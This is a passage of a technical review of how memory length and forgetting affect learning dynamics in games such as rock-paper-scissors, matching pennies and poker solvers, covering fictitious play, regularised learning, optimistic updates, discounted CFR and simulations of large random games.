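Burridge, Gao and Mao (2015), in *Does good memory help you win games?*, found a similar pattern in a game that lacks the circular structure of rock-paper-scissors. Agents choose between two urns, one of which yields twice as much on average, and split the yield with everyone else who chose the same urn. With one set of parameters, stable cycles appeared once agents averaged over more than about 400 past rounds. Long- and short-memory agents again coexisted.

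In the urn game, the sharpness of choice has an upper limit, so beyond some point a longer memory mainly makes the agents' information older. The critical memory length is then inversely proportional to the rate at which agents switch urns, whereas in rock-paper-scissors it is inversely proportional to the square root of ε. The urn agents' memory must also span about half a cycle before oscillations begin. Moving to the less crowded urn restores the balance directly, so relative to the cycle's length, information must be much older than in rock-paper-scissors to destabilize the system.

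### Rewards that arrive late

Late rewards can also make a learner act on old information, however it weights them. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) covers an "optimistic" form of follow-the-regularised-leader, which counts the latest reward an extra time as a forecast of the next one. Without delay, the last iterate of this rule converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games. In the paper's example, even a one-round delay makes the learners' strategies spiral outwards.

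Adding a delay to Galla's linearised rule for summed scores shows how much it matters. With β = 0.1, the longest memory at which the centre is stable falls from about 600 updates to about 200 if each reward arrives one round late, and to about 120 with two rounds of delay. For small β and a delay of d rounds, stability requires

λ > (d + ½) · β²/3

The ½ is the overshoot from finite steps, which occurs even without delay. Counting the latest reward once more subtracts 1 from the bracket. Without delay, the bracket becomes −½, so the spiral shrinks even at λ = 0, where learners never forget. With one round of delay, the bracket is +½ and the spiral grows at λ = 0. By this calculation, a heavier weight on the forecast can compensate for a longer delay.

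### Power-law memory

Under exponential forgetting, a reward loses the same fraction of its weight in every round. People may not forget this way. Lubashevsky and Kanemoto (2009), in *Scale-free memory model for multiagent reinforcement learning*, argue that events from yesterday and last week feel far apart in time, while two events from over a month ago, equally far apart, feel almost simultaneous. They gave softmax learners a summed score in which a reward of age s has a weight proportional to

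1 / s^(1 − a), with a between 0 and 1

Each doubling of a reward's age then reduces its weight by a fixed fraction, about 6% at a = 0.91 and 29% at a = 0.5. An exponent closer to 1 means longer memory, but the memory has no fixed span comparable to 1/λ.

Lubashevsky and Kanemoto let a tie pay both players a bonus c, while a win still pays 1 and a loss −1. In continuous time, small deviations from the centre grow if

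a > (2/π) · arctan(√3/c)

The threshold is 0.67 for c = 1 and 0.909 for c = 0.25. For c = 0, the standard zero-sum game, it is 1, so no allowed exponent makes the centre unstable. This agrees with the continuous-time result for exponential forgetting. The condition does not depend on the intensity of choice β because β only sets how fast the learners move, and this kind of memory has no time scale of its own to compare with that speed.

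In simulations with c = 0.25 and a = 0.91, just past the threshold, the outcome depended on the starting point. Some pairs of learners settled into a limit cycle in which they took turns beating each other. Other pairs moved in step, mostly choosing the same move and collecting the bonus for ties. The swings in these pairs grew in amplitude and period for as long as the simulation ran.

Lubashevsky and Kanemoto found no such growth when they gave the learners exponential memory, and they suggest that limiting memory capacity would stop it. The turn-taking cycle also appeared at a = 0.905, slightly below the threshold, where small deviations fade but large ones can persist. When they set a to 0.904, every oscillation they started died out. The growing swings are a clear case of amplification, since the cycle becomes wider and slower. But they occurred in a game that rewards players for tying,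 and the same equations predict no instability at the centre of the standard game.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player chooses the best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves, with every move weighted equally. This is experience-weighted attraction with a plain-average score and an unlimited β. Researchers have since adapted the method to neural networks.

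*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence of moves in standard rock-paper-scissors when players use a fixed rule to choose between equally good moves. A player chooses rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. Each run is two rounds longer than the last because a longer record takes longer to overturn. If both players start alike, they always choose the same move, so every round is a tie.

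After 900 rounds, each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The average strategy has an exploitability of about 0.022, which falls in proportion to 1/√t at the ends of such laps, where t is the number of rounds. The current strategy is still a single move, with an exploitability of 1. The runs keep getting longer, so the cycle slows but never ends.

Fictitious play's average converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that it always does so at a rate of 1/√t, but Wang disproved this with a ten-move game built from three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. In that game the gap to equilibrium closes no faster than t^(−1/3), even though no best responses tie after the first step.

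### Shapley's cycle

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that outside zero-sum games even the average can fail to converge. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) explains his result with two versions of rock-paper-scissors. Each cell of the table shows the row player's payoff, first in game A and then in game B.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
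| Rock | 0 / 0 | −1 / −3 | 3 / 1 |
| Paper | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 | −1 / −2 |
| Scissors | −1 / −3 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The two games have similar equilibria, with probabilities for rock, paper and scissors of 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28 in A and 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41 in B. But wins are larger than losses in A and smaller than losses in B, so a player's average equilibrium payoff per round is about 0.53 in A and about -0.53 in B. In games with this circular structure, and with ties worth 0, the sign of that payoff determines whether the equilibrium is stable under smooth best-response learning. Players move toward the equilibrium in A and away from it in B.

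Benaïm and colleagues consider a large population whose members meet at random and see what everyone played. The members share a belief about the population's mix and play the best response to it. In game B this belief approaches a triangle around the equilibrium, with corners at (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.22, 0.67, 0.11) and (0.08, 0.23, 0.69). Along each side, everyone plays the same move until another becomes the best response. A closed path of this kind is called a Shapley polygon.

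The belief can weight all past rounds equally, or it can favour recent ones by giving the newest round a weight of λ and multiplying the older weights by 1 − λ. When λ is small, both kinds of belief follow essentially the same triangle, but at very different speeds.

With equal weighting, each new round shifts the belief less than the one before. The corners of the triangle imply that the total number of rounds grows 18-fold with every lap. If one lap ends at round 1,000, the next ends at about round 18,000. With recency weighting, the speed stays constant and a lap takes about 2.9/λ rounds, which is about 290 rounds for a memory of 100 and 2,900 for a memory of 1,000.

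The time average of play also differs. An equally weighted belief is the time average, so the average travels around the triangle forever. With recency weighting, every lap takes the same time, so the average settles. As λ shrinks, it approaches (0.29, 0.34, 0.37), the share of each lap that the population spends on each move. Benaïm and colleagues call this point the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon".

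In game B, the payoffs therefore determine whether the cycle exists, while memory affects its period and whether the time average settles. The analysis assumes that players nearly always choose the best response. With a low enough β, softmax noise can instead stabilise the centre, whatever the value of λ.

The TASP is so close to game B's equilibrium that someone who measured only average play could mistake cycling for equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues therefore describe a game with a fourth move that has a probability of 85% in equilibrium and zero in the TASP, which lets experimenters tell the two apart in people. Cycling can also be better for the players than equilibrium. On game B's triangle they earn about 0 on average, while at equilibrium they lose 0.53.

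### Constant forgetting in the zero-sum game

In the standard game, smooth best-response learning leads to the centre. Learning with a fixed λ and separate steps does not:

x(new) = (1 − λ) · x(old) + λ · best response to x(old)

*Discretized Best-Response Dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Bednarik and Hofbauer, 2017) proves that the centre repels at every λ. The best response is always a single move, however small its advantage, so the steps do not get smaller as x nears the centre. As a result, x keeps overshooting the centre and ends up in a triangular band around it. The distance from the centre to the band's outer edge is roughly proportional to √λ, so longer memory (a smaller λ) narrows the widest possible cycle.

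Gaivão and Peixe (2019) showed in *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics...* that almost every starting point leads to an exactly repeating cycle. In the zero-sum game, the possible cycle lengths are multiples of 3, up to a maximum that rises with memory, and the starting point determines the length. The table uses their formulas and Bednarik and Hofbauer's outer limit. Width is how far a move's probability can exceed one third when the best response changes.

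| Memory-loss rate λ | Approximate memory | Zero-sum game: maximum width | Zero-sum game: cycle lengths | Losses cost twice what wins pay: shortest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 rounds | 0.145 | 3 to 15 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 100 rounds | 0.053 | 3 to 51 | 207 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 rounds | 0.018 | 3 to 162 | 2,079 |

If losses are larger than wins, the cycle approaches a Shapley triangle as memory lengthens. It slows roughly in proportion to memory length but does not shrink towards the centre. In the zero-sum game, the widest cycle becomes narrower and slower as memory lengthens.

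This seems to contradict Burridge's finding that a longer memory can create a cycle in the zero-sum game. The results differ because λ controls both how far back the memory reaches and how fast x changes, so a longer memory also means smaller steps. This kind of memory corresponds to Burridge's passive memory, which is also stabilising. By contrast, a longer window at a fixed ε makes the information older without slowing the agents down.

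A narrow cycle in x can still leave the current strategy easy to exploit, depending on what x represents. If x is a population's mix, and a fraction λ of its members switch to the best response at each step, the population stays close to equilibrium when λ is small. But a single learner whose belief is x still plays one move at a time, and an opponent who knows the rule can beat it every round.

### Strategies that depend on earlier moves

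In the games that Fujimoto and colleagues study, players condition their moves on the last n rounds. This memory is part of the strategy, not the learning rule, so a player with n = 1 could learn with long or short reward memory. In rock-paper-scissors, a player's strategy has 2 independent probabilities when n = 0, 18 when n = 1 and 162 when n = 2. Changing n therefore changes the size of the learning problem, and comparing different values of n doesn't measure the effect of λ.

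The learners in this study adjust each probability in the direction that raises their long-run payoff against the opponent's current strategy. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in two-move zero-sum games without a dominant move, letting players react to the last round does not change the equilibrium. At equilibrium, each player uses the same probabilities whatever happened in the last round.

Learning still becomes less stable. With n = 0 and very small steps, the players stay on the closed loops of the replicator equations. With n = 1, the probabilities for each history trace their own loop at first, but the loops gradually disturb one another and the players drift outwards. In one pair of runs, changing a single starting probability from 0.8 to 0.801 eventually produced a completely different path.

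In simulations of rock-paper-scissors, the distance from equilibrium also grew, and the players spent longer and longer near strategies that always or never choose a given move. Fujimoto and colleagues note that in such cycles even the time-averaged strategies generally fail to converge, so they would not reliably recover the equilibrium.

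## Proofs about algorithms that never forget

A learner with λ = 0 adds up all its past rewards without discounting any, as many standard algorithms do. When two such learners play a zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every move, their strategies cycle forever in continuous time and spiral outwards in discrete time. A small correction makes them converge, but in some games the stored rewards delay convergence almost without limit.

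### Follow-the-regularised-leader

These algorithms belong to the follow-the-regularised-leader family. Let Sᵢ be the total that move i has earned so far, or would have earned. The learner plays the mix x that maximises

Σᵢ xᵢSᵢ − h(x)

The first term favours the leader, the move with the highest total. The second term, the regulariser, penalises lopsided mixes. Without it the learner would always play the leader, as in fictitious play.

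If h(x) = (1/β) · Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ, the best mix is the softmax of the totals, with intensity β. This is multiplicative weights, the best-known member of the family. It is named for its update, which multiplies each move's probability by exp(β · payoff) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The learner needs no separate record of the past, because its current mix already reflects the totals. If rock's total is 50 points above paper's and paper then earns one point more per round, paper takes 50 rounds to catch up.

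These rules are attractive because they limit regret, the amount by which a learner falls short of the best fixed strategy. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) show that in continuous time, total regret never exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest values of h, whatever the opponent does. For softmax in rock-paper-scissors, that difference is (ln 3)/β, or about 11 points at β = 0.1, so the average regret after 1,000 units of time is at most 0.011.

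### Why continuous play returns to its start

Learners can have a low average shortfall and still cycle forever. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that when two of these learners play a zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium in continuous time, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This is called Poincaré recurrence.

One half of the proof shows that, for softmax learners in rock-paper-scissors, the sum of the two learners' Kullback-Leibler divergences from equilibrium stays constant. Each learner's divergence rises at a rate of β times its current payoff, so a learner moves away from equilibrium when winning and towards it when losing. One learner's winnings are the other's losses, so these changes cancel. The pair can therefore neither reach the equilibrium nor drift to the edge, where some move has zero probability.

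The other half is the constant volume that Sato and Crutchfield found for perfect memory. A region of starting points keeps its volume because each learner's scores change at rates that depend on the opponent's mix, not on the learner's own scores. The constant divergence confines the paths to a bounded space. A region of fixed volume moving through a bounded space must eventually overlap places it has already been, and Poincaré showed in 1890 that almost every path then returns close to where it started.

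The result holds even if each learner uses a different regulariser, but it changes if no equilibrium includes every move. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three. The learners would gradually abandon it and then cycle among the rest. Learners settle completely only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always makes the same move.

*No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extends recurrence to harmonic games, a wider class of games with conflicting interests that includes games with many players. In a harmonic game, whenever one player would gain by moving to some outcome, others would gain by moving away from it. Every finite game is the sum of a harmonic game and a potential game, in which the players' interests align. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) studies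 populations whose members differ in many traits, which could be the parameters of a policy. If such a population follows the replicator equation in a symmetric zero-sum game, its evolution reduces to a set of coupled oscillators that show the same recurrence.

### Why separate steps spiral outwards

Updating in discrete steps, as a program does, makes the cycles grow instead of staying steady. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that multiplicative weights moves away from a fully mixed equilibrium, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) proves that the learners' strategies approach the boundary of the strategy space with any constant step size.

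The linear calculation for rock-paper-scissors already showed an overshoot near the centre. A short argument, which Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, state in terms of energy, covers every distance from it. Plotted against the learners' scores, their total divergence is shaped like a bowl. Continuous play follows a level line around the bowl. A separate step follows the tangent to that line, and because the bowl curves upwards, the step ends higher up. For small β, the divergence rises at each update by about

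½β²V

where V measures how much the payoffs of a learner's moves differ. It is the variance of those payoffs, weighted by how often the learner plays each move, and added up over the two learners.

At the start of Garrido-Merchán's run, V is about 0.026 and β is 0.1, so the first update raises the divergence by only 0.00013. But V grows along with the divergence, so later updates raise the divergence by more.

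The order of updating also matters. In the standard version, both learners respond to the same past round. If they take turns, the second responds to a strategy that the first has already changed. Feng, Piliouras and Wang (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy of Learning in Games*, explain that alternating updates preserve the structure of continuous-time play, so the learners keep cycling without the usual outward spiral. The cycle can still be hard to predict. They started 400 copies of a rock-paper-scissors learner within a small square of strategies and updated the players in turn. The copies eventually scattered across the whole strategy space, and the variance in one move's probability grew 400-fold.

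All of this is compatible with the convergence of the time average. The usual proof for separate steps requires step sizes that shrink over time, but Bailey and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that constant step sizes are enough for one member of the family, online gradient descent, in games with two moves per player. Their proof relies on the outward movement.

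### Noise favours the extremes

In practice, learners estimate payoffs from samples, so their totals contain errors. A learner with λ = 0 never discards these errors. Suppose two moves are equally good, but chance shifts the measured difference between them by about one point each round. After 10,000 rounds, the total difference will typically be about 100 points. With β = 0.1, the learner would then play the move with the higher total about 22,000 times as often as the other, unless the opponent's reaction corrected the imbalance.

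Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, analysed these algorithms in continuous time with random shocks added to the payoffs. They proved that in any game, at any level of noise, within a finite time every player comes arbitrarily close to always playing a single move. A player may then start mixing moves again, but keeps returning to playing almost only that move or another one. Play can settle only at an equilibrium in which every player sticks to one move, and rock-paper-scissors has no such equilibrium.

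In zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, noise therefore replaces the steady cycle with a drift towards the boundary. The learners leave any region around the equilibrium in finite time, and their average time to return is infinite. As with separate steps, this happens because random movement on a bowl-shaped surface leads upwards on average. In Galla's model, by contrast, memory is finite, so errors fade, and sampling noise can sustain a cycle of limited width around a stable centre.

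### Counting the latest reward twice

For an optimistic learner, which counts the latest reward an extra time, the multiplicative weights update becomes

xᵢ(new) ∝ xᵢ(old) · exp(β · (2 · latest payoff − previous payoff))

If a move's payoff has just risen, the learner acts as if it will rise again by the same amount. In a cycle, this turns the step slightly inwards, towards where the opponent is heading.

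For small β, the correction lowers the divergence by about β²V per update. Updating in separate steps raises it by ½β²V, so it falls by ½β²V overall. Near the centre of rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1, the divergence would halve about every 210 updates, and without the correction it would double in the same time. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that if the game has a fully mixed equilibrium and the steps are small enough, the fall is always between 1/20 and 5/4 of β²V. If there is only one equilibrium, the last iterate must then converge to it. Daskalakis and Panageas first proved this convergence in 2019 by other means.

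The correction works beyond two-player games. Legacci and colleagues proved that in harmonic games, learners that use an optimistic step or a related look-ahead converge to a Nash equilibrium from any starting point. Each player's total regret also stays below a constant. Without the look-ahead, learning in discrete steps can leave the players in a permanent cycle of best responses.

Convergence can be slow, because progress depends on V, which is close to zero when both learners almost always make the same move.

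### A game in which stored rewards cause overshooting

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) presents a simple game that shows the problem. The row player pays the column player the amount in the table, where δ is a small positive number.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 1/(1 + δ) and the column player chooses Left with probability 1/(2 + 2δ). For δ = 0.01, these probabilities are 99.0% and 49.5%.

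In a round, Right can earn the column player up to 1 more than Left, but Left can earn at most δ more than Right. The difficulty is that the column player can therefore learn to avoid Left quickly but return to it only slowly.

Cai and colleagues divide the path of two optimistic learners into three phases. The numbers below, for optimistic multiplicative weights with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, come from a new approximate calculation, not from the paper.

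1. Both players start at 50%. Right earns more than Left, so the column player moves towards Right. This makes Top the better choice for the row player, who passes 99% Top after about 130 updates. By then the column player chooses Left less than 8% of the time.
2. Left is now the better choice, but by at most 0.01 points a round, and the column player needs about 2,500 updates to return to 49.5%. Throughout this time Top does better than Bottom, and the row player's total for Top builds up a lead of more than 600 points.
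3. The column player passes 49.5% and Bottom becomes the better choice. But the row player must first work off the 600-point lead, at no more than about half a point per round. It therefore keeps choosing Top for about another 2,500 updates. Left remains slightly better than Right all this while, so the column player continues past equilibrium, to about 92%.

The duality gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. It starts at 0.25, falls to about 0.005 as the column player passes 49.5%, and rises to 0.43 at the end of the third phase. After about 5,000 updates, the players are easier to exploit than when they began. Someone who stopped the run halfway would have concluded that it had almost converged.

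The players then begin another lap. The laps shrink as the optimistic correction takes effect, and the players eventually approach equilibrium. But the second and third phases each last about 2.5/(βδ) updates, so dividing δ by ten makes them ten times as long and does little to reduce the overshoot.

By the general theorem, for every small enough δ and any fixed step size below a certain limit, the gap is still at least some constant, independent of δ, after a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. So no upper bound on the gap that holds for every game with two moves per player can shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows, because after any number of rounds, some such game still has a large gap. The theorem covers several common regularisers, and Cai and colleagues extend it to games with more moves.

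Smaller steps do not help, because they slow both the correction and the learning. Cai and colleagues expect the problem to persist if the step size changes during training. In their simulations with an adaptive step size, the cycles became smaller but took more updates to complete.

### Storing a lead or clipping it

Another algorithm, optimistic gradient descent-ascent, avoids this problem because it stores no totals. At each update it shifts the probabilities directly, in proportion to the payoffs and again with the optimistic correction, and then moves to the nearest valid mix. Once Top has a probability of 1, another win for Top changes nothing, since the probability can't rise higher.

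This removes the 600-point lead. With a step size of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a row player that always chooses Top starts to change as soon as the column player passes 49.5%. It is back at 99% about 30 updates later, and by then the column player has overshot by only about one percentage point. For this algorithm, the last iterate's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, with a factor that depends on the number of moves and the size of the payoffs but not on δ.

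The most informative comparison is with follow-the-regularised-leader using a squared penalty, h(x) = Σ xᵢ²/(2η), where η is the step size. This learner also moves to the nearest valid mix, but only when choosing what to play, and it keeps the unclipped totals for the next update. The two algorithms make the same moves as long as no probability reaches zero. When one does, follow-the-regularised-leader stores the excess that the other algorithm discards, and the theorem applies to the version that stores it. Since the step size, penalty and optimistic correction are the same in both, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of memory.

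### How far the theorem reaches

Optimistic gradient descent-ascent is "forgetful" only in the sense that it discards the part of a lead that could no longer affect its strategy. It has no memory-loss rate and doesn't discount old rewards by age, so the theorem doesn't show that a positive λ would speed up convergence. A positive λ would limit the stored lead to about 0.5/λ points in this game, but it would also move the resting point away from the Nash equilibrium.

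The theorem is also about worst-case speed. In any fixed game with a single equilibrium, optimistic multiplicative weights converges, and its time average approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/T. The games in which it converges slowly have an equilibrium that plays some move very rarely. Standard rock-paper-scissors is as far from this as a three-move game can be, because its equilibrium plays all three moves equally often, and optimistic learners with small steps converge easily in it.

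Lazarsfeld and colleagues worked out how the delay depends on the rarest equilibrium move, whose probability they also call δ. Their bound on the divergence shrinks exponentially over time, but at a rate that is exponentially small in 1/δ. They also found games with two moves per player in which the actual decline is about that slow. The delay can also occur when the equilibrium gives every move the same probability. In some of these games, large changes in strategy barely affect payoffs, so the learners receive little information about how to adjust.

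Whether good strategies appear during training matters to anyone choosing which version of an agent to keep. In games with two moves per player and a fully mixed equilibrium, Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that if both players start from even mixes, the best pair of strategies in the first T rounds has a gap of at most about 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. The halfway point of the run described above is an example. But finding the best pair requires measuring exploitability, which takes a lot of computation in large games. Keeping a pair from a random round is much less reliable. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) proves that for optimistic multiplicative weights, the expected gap of such a pair can shrink as slowly as 1/ln T. With the squared penalty and stored totals, that gap can fail to shrink at all within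 the rounds played.

### Old regrets in poker solvers

Programs that compute poker strategies offer practical evidence on the same question. Most use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs a separate small learner at every decision point, defined by the player's own cards and the betting so far. Each learner keeps a regret for every action, which is the total by which that action would have done better than the learner's actual mix of actions.

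In the original version, the learners use regret matching, which ignores actions with negative total regret and plays the others in proportion to their totals. Regret matching plus also resets any negative total to zero after each update. Suppose raising does worse than the current mix by one point a round for 600 rounds, then becomes better by one point a round. Under regret matching, its total has fallen to −600 and the player won't raise again for 600 rounds, whereas regret matching plus has kept the total at zero, so the player raises in the next round.

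According to Cai and colleagues, other researchers have shown that regret matching and regret matching plus correspond to the squared-penalty versions of follow-the-regularised-leader and gradient descent, respectively. Regret matching plus performs far better in large games, although the two have similar theoretical guarantees. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) reports that both have a worst-case total regret proportional to √T but often do much better in practice. Researchers had already suspected that stored negative regret was slowing regret matching down, and the theorem supports that explanation but does not prove it for poker.

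In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced discounted CFR, which shrinks old regrets gradually. At round t it multiplies each old total by

t^a / (t^a + 1)

with one exponent a for positive totals and another for negative ones. They recommended 1.5 and 0. With an exponent of 0 the factor is always ½, so the learner halves its negative regrets every round. In the poker example, the total for raising could never fall below −2, and the player would raise again after two rounds. According to *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026), Brown and Sandholm found that this setting consistently outperformed CFR+, the solver built on regret matching plus, when they also gave later rounds more weight in the average strategy and updated the players in turn.

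Positive regrets last much longer. Their discount factor is 0.97 at round 10 and 0.999 at round 100. A positive regret from round 1 eventually falls to about 11% of its original weight, one from round 10 to about 53%, and one from round 100 to about 82%, provided the total stays positive. Discounted CFR thus has no fixed memory length. Negative regrets fade almost at once, while the positive regrets that fade are mainly those from the first few dozen rounds.

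Regret matching depends only on the proportions between regrets, so multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change play. Summed and averaged regrets therefore produce the same play, and a longer memory can't sharpen choices merely by making the totals larger, as it can for softmax learners. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes a version of regret matching plus that multiplies the totals by a chosen factor each round. Setting that factor to a constant 1 − λ would give a direct test of memory length, although a shorter memory would still give each new round more weight relative to the total.

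### Discount schedules from a language model

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) automated the search for better schedules in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. They started from CFR+ and scored each version by its exploitability on four small games after 1,000 rounds.

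The result was volatility-adaptive discounted CFR. When recent regrets are large, it lowers both exponents so that old regrets lose weight faster. It also adds an optimistic forecast, enlarges new positive regrets by 10%, and leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average strategy. Tested against earlier methods on 18 games, including the four from the search, it had the lowest exploitability in 15.

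Li and colleagues then removed one feature at a time. The table shows how many times higher the exploitability typically became.

| Feature removed | Four games used in the search | Fourteen other games |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for volatility | 7 | 1.07 |
| Enlarged positive regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| Optimistic forecast | 10 million | 8 |
| Different discounts for positive and negative regrets | 16,000 | 12 |
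| Leaving out the first 500 rounds | 180,000 | 100 |

The feature that gave the algorithm its name barely matters outside the games used to design the algorithm. Unequal discounting does matter, which fits the idea that stored negative regret is harmful. But on the new games, leaving the early rounds out of the final average strategy has the largest effect, and this doesn't change how the learner treats old rewards.

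Li and colleagues also built a simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR, from the three features with the largest effects. On the fourteen new games, its exploitability was typically about 24% lower than the full version's. It uses exponents of 1.5 for positive regrets and −0.1 for negative ones. The negative exponent discounts negative regrets only modestly more than Brown and Sandholm's setting does, although Li and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of forgetting. The factor for negative regrets falls from 0.44 at round 10 to 0.33 at round 1,000, compared with a constant 0.5 in Brown and Sandholm's setting. Under either rule, almost nothing of a negative regret remains after ten rounds.

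The algorithms come from a single run of the search, have no proof of convergence, and were tested only on games small enough for exact calculation. The scores also measure the average strategy, so they show that discarding old negative regrets helps a solver produce a good average, but not whether its last iterate stops cycling.

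## Simulations across many games

Theorists study rock-paper-scissors because it cycles, so it can't show how common cycling is. In simulations of large, randomly generated games, play often fails to settle, particularly when learners have long memories. But these simulations sum past rewards into scores, so longer memory also makes learners favor the higher-scoring actions more strongly. In a simple traffic game, by contrast, forgetting makes the equilibrium less stable.

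### Random games with 50 moves

Galla and Farmer had pairs of softmax learners play games with 50 moves per player. They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution, kept them fixed during play, and controlled the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At a correlation of −1 the game is zero-sum, and at 0 the two players' payoffs are independent. They scaled the payoffs so that, against an opponent who plays every move equally often, the moves' average payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. The learners knew each other's exact move probabilities and used β = 0.01.

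Play settled when memory was short and the game was close to zero-sum, but not when memory was long and the players' payoffs were nearly uncorrelated. Some of the unsettled runs ended in limit cycles, but many were chaotic and never repeated. In the most irregular example, a move could dominate for a while and later be played with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². In large games, then, long memory often leads to play that is less regular than the cycles in rock-paper-scissors.

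Galla and Farmer also calculated the boundary between settled and unsettled play for very large games in continuous time. In zero-sum games, any forgetting makes play settle, as in standard rock-paper-scissors. With uncorrelated payoffs, play settles only if λ/β exceeds about 1.65, which at β = 0.01 means a memory of at most about 60 updates.

When λ is large relative to β, the learners forget so fast that they stay close to playing every move equally often, so play can settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Even at the boundary for uncorrelated payoffs, the theory implies that the most common of 50 moves has a probability of only about 11%. Play is therefore stable at short memory partly because the learners learn very little about the game.

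### Longer memory or sharper choice

Only the ratio λ/β matters in continuous time, so halving λ has the same effect on stability as doubling β. Because Galla and Farmer used summed scores, their results can't separate the effect of remembering more from the effect of choosing more sharply.

Averaging the scores in effect replaces β with λβ, so the ratio λ/β becomes 1/β and no longer depends on memory length. In large games with uncorrelated payoffs, long-memory learners with averaged scores settle if β is below about 0.61, whether they remember 100 updates or 10,000.

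The finding that long memory makes complicated games harder to learn therefore applies to learners who sum their scores. These simulations give no reason to expect the same for learners who average them.

### More than two players

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extended the analysis to games with p players. Sanders, Galla and Farmer found that in large games with uncorrelated payoffs, play settles if λ/β exceeds √(e(p − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718. The table gives the corresponding limits on memory and sharpness of choice.

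| Players | λ/β must exceed | Summed score, β = 0.01: longest stable memory | Averaged score, long memory: highest stable β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 61 updates | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 43 updates | 0.43 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 30 updates | 0.30 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 20 updates | 0.20 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 6 updates | 0.06 |

The number of players matters even more in zero-sum games. With two players, any forgetting is enough to make play converge in continuous time, but with three or more, chaos occurs over a range of λ/β. The convergence result for rock-paper-scissors therefore doesn't extend to zero-sum games with more players, such as poker at a full table.

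These limits rely more on theory than on simulation, because the number of payoffs grows very fast with the number of players. A game with ten players and ten moves each has 100 billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues could simulate games with 50 moves per player for two players, but only 12 for three and 4 for five. In the five-player simulations, play settled at somewhat longer memories than the theory for infinitely large games predicts.

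Long memory has a different effect when the players' interests are aligned. Sanders and colleagues found that such games then have many resting points, and the starting strategies determine which one the learners reach. Near the border with competitive games, some runs looked chaotic for a long time before suddenly settling, so anyone who stopped them early would have wrongly recorded them as permanently unstable.

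### Best-reply cycles as a warning sign

Memory and sharpness are properties of the learner. The game also matters, and the simplest cases have two moves per player. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, found that play fails to settle when the best replies form a cycle and the players adapt quickly enough. Matching pennies is the standard example. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. With summed scores and payoffs of 1 and −1, their equations give the stability condition

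λ > 1 − √(1 − β²)

The stability condition for matching pennies is the rock-paper-scissors condition with β² in place of β²/3. At β = 0.1, matching pennies is stable for memories up to about 200 updates, compared with 600 for rock-paper-scissors.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, tested whether such cycles predict failure to settle in larger games. Suppose two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move. They end up either at an equilibrium in which each always makes the same move, called a pure equilibrium, or in a cycle. If a game's cycles involve C moves per player and it has n pure equilibria, the predicted rate of failure is

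C / (C + n)

In rock-paper-scissors, each player cycles through all three moves and there is no pure equilibrium, so the prediction is 100%. For a game with one pure equilibrium and one cycle of two moves per player, the prediction is 67%.

The simulations ran six learning rules, including fictitious play, the replicator equations and experience-weighted attraction, on 1,000 generated games with 20 moves and uncorrelated payoffs. Each rule started from 100 different points in each game. For every rule, the prediction accounted for more than 75% of the variation in how often play failed to settle. This figure compares averages over games with the same numbers and lengths of cycles and the same number of pure equilibria, so it is less informative about any single game.

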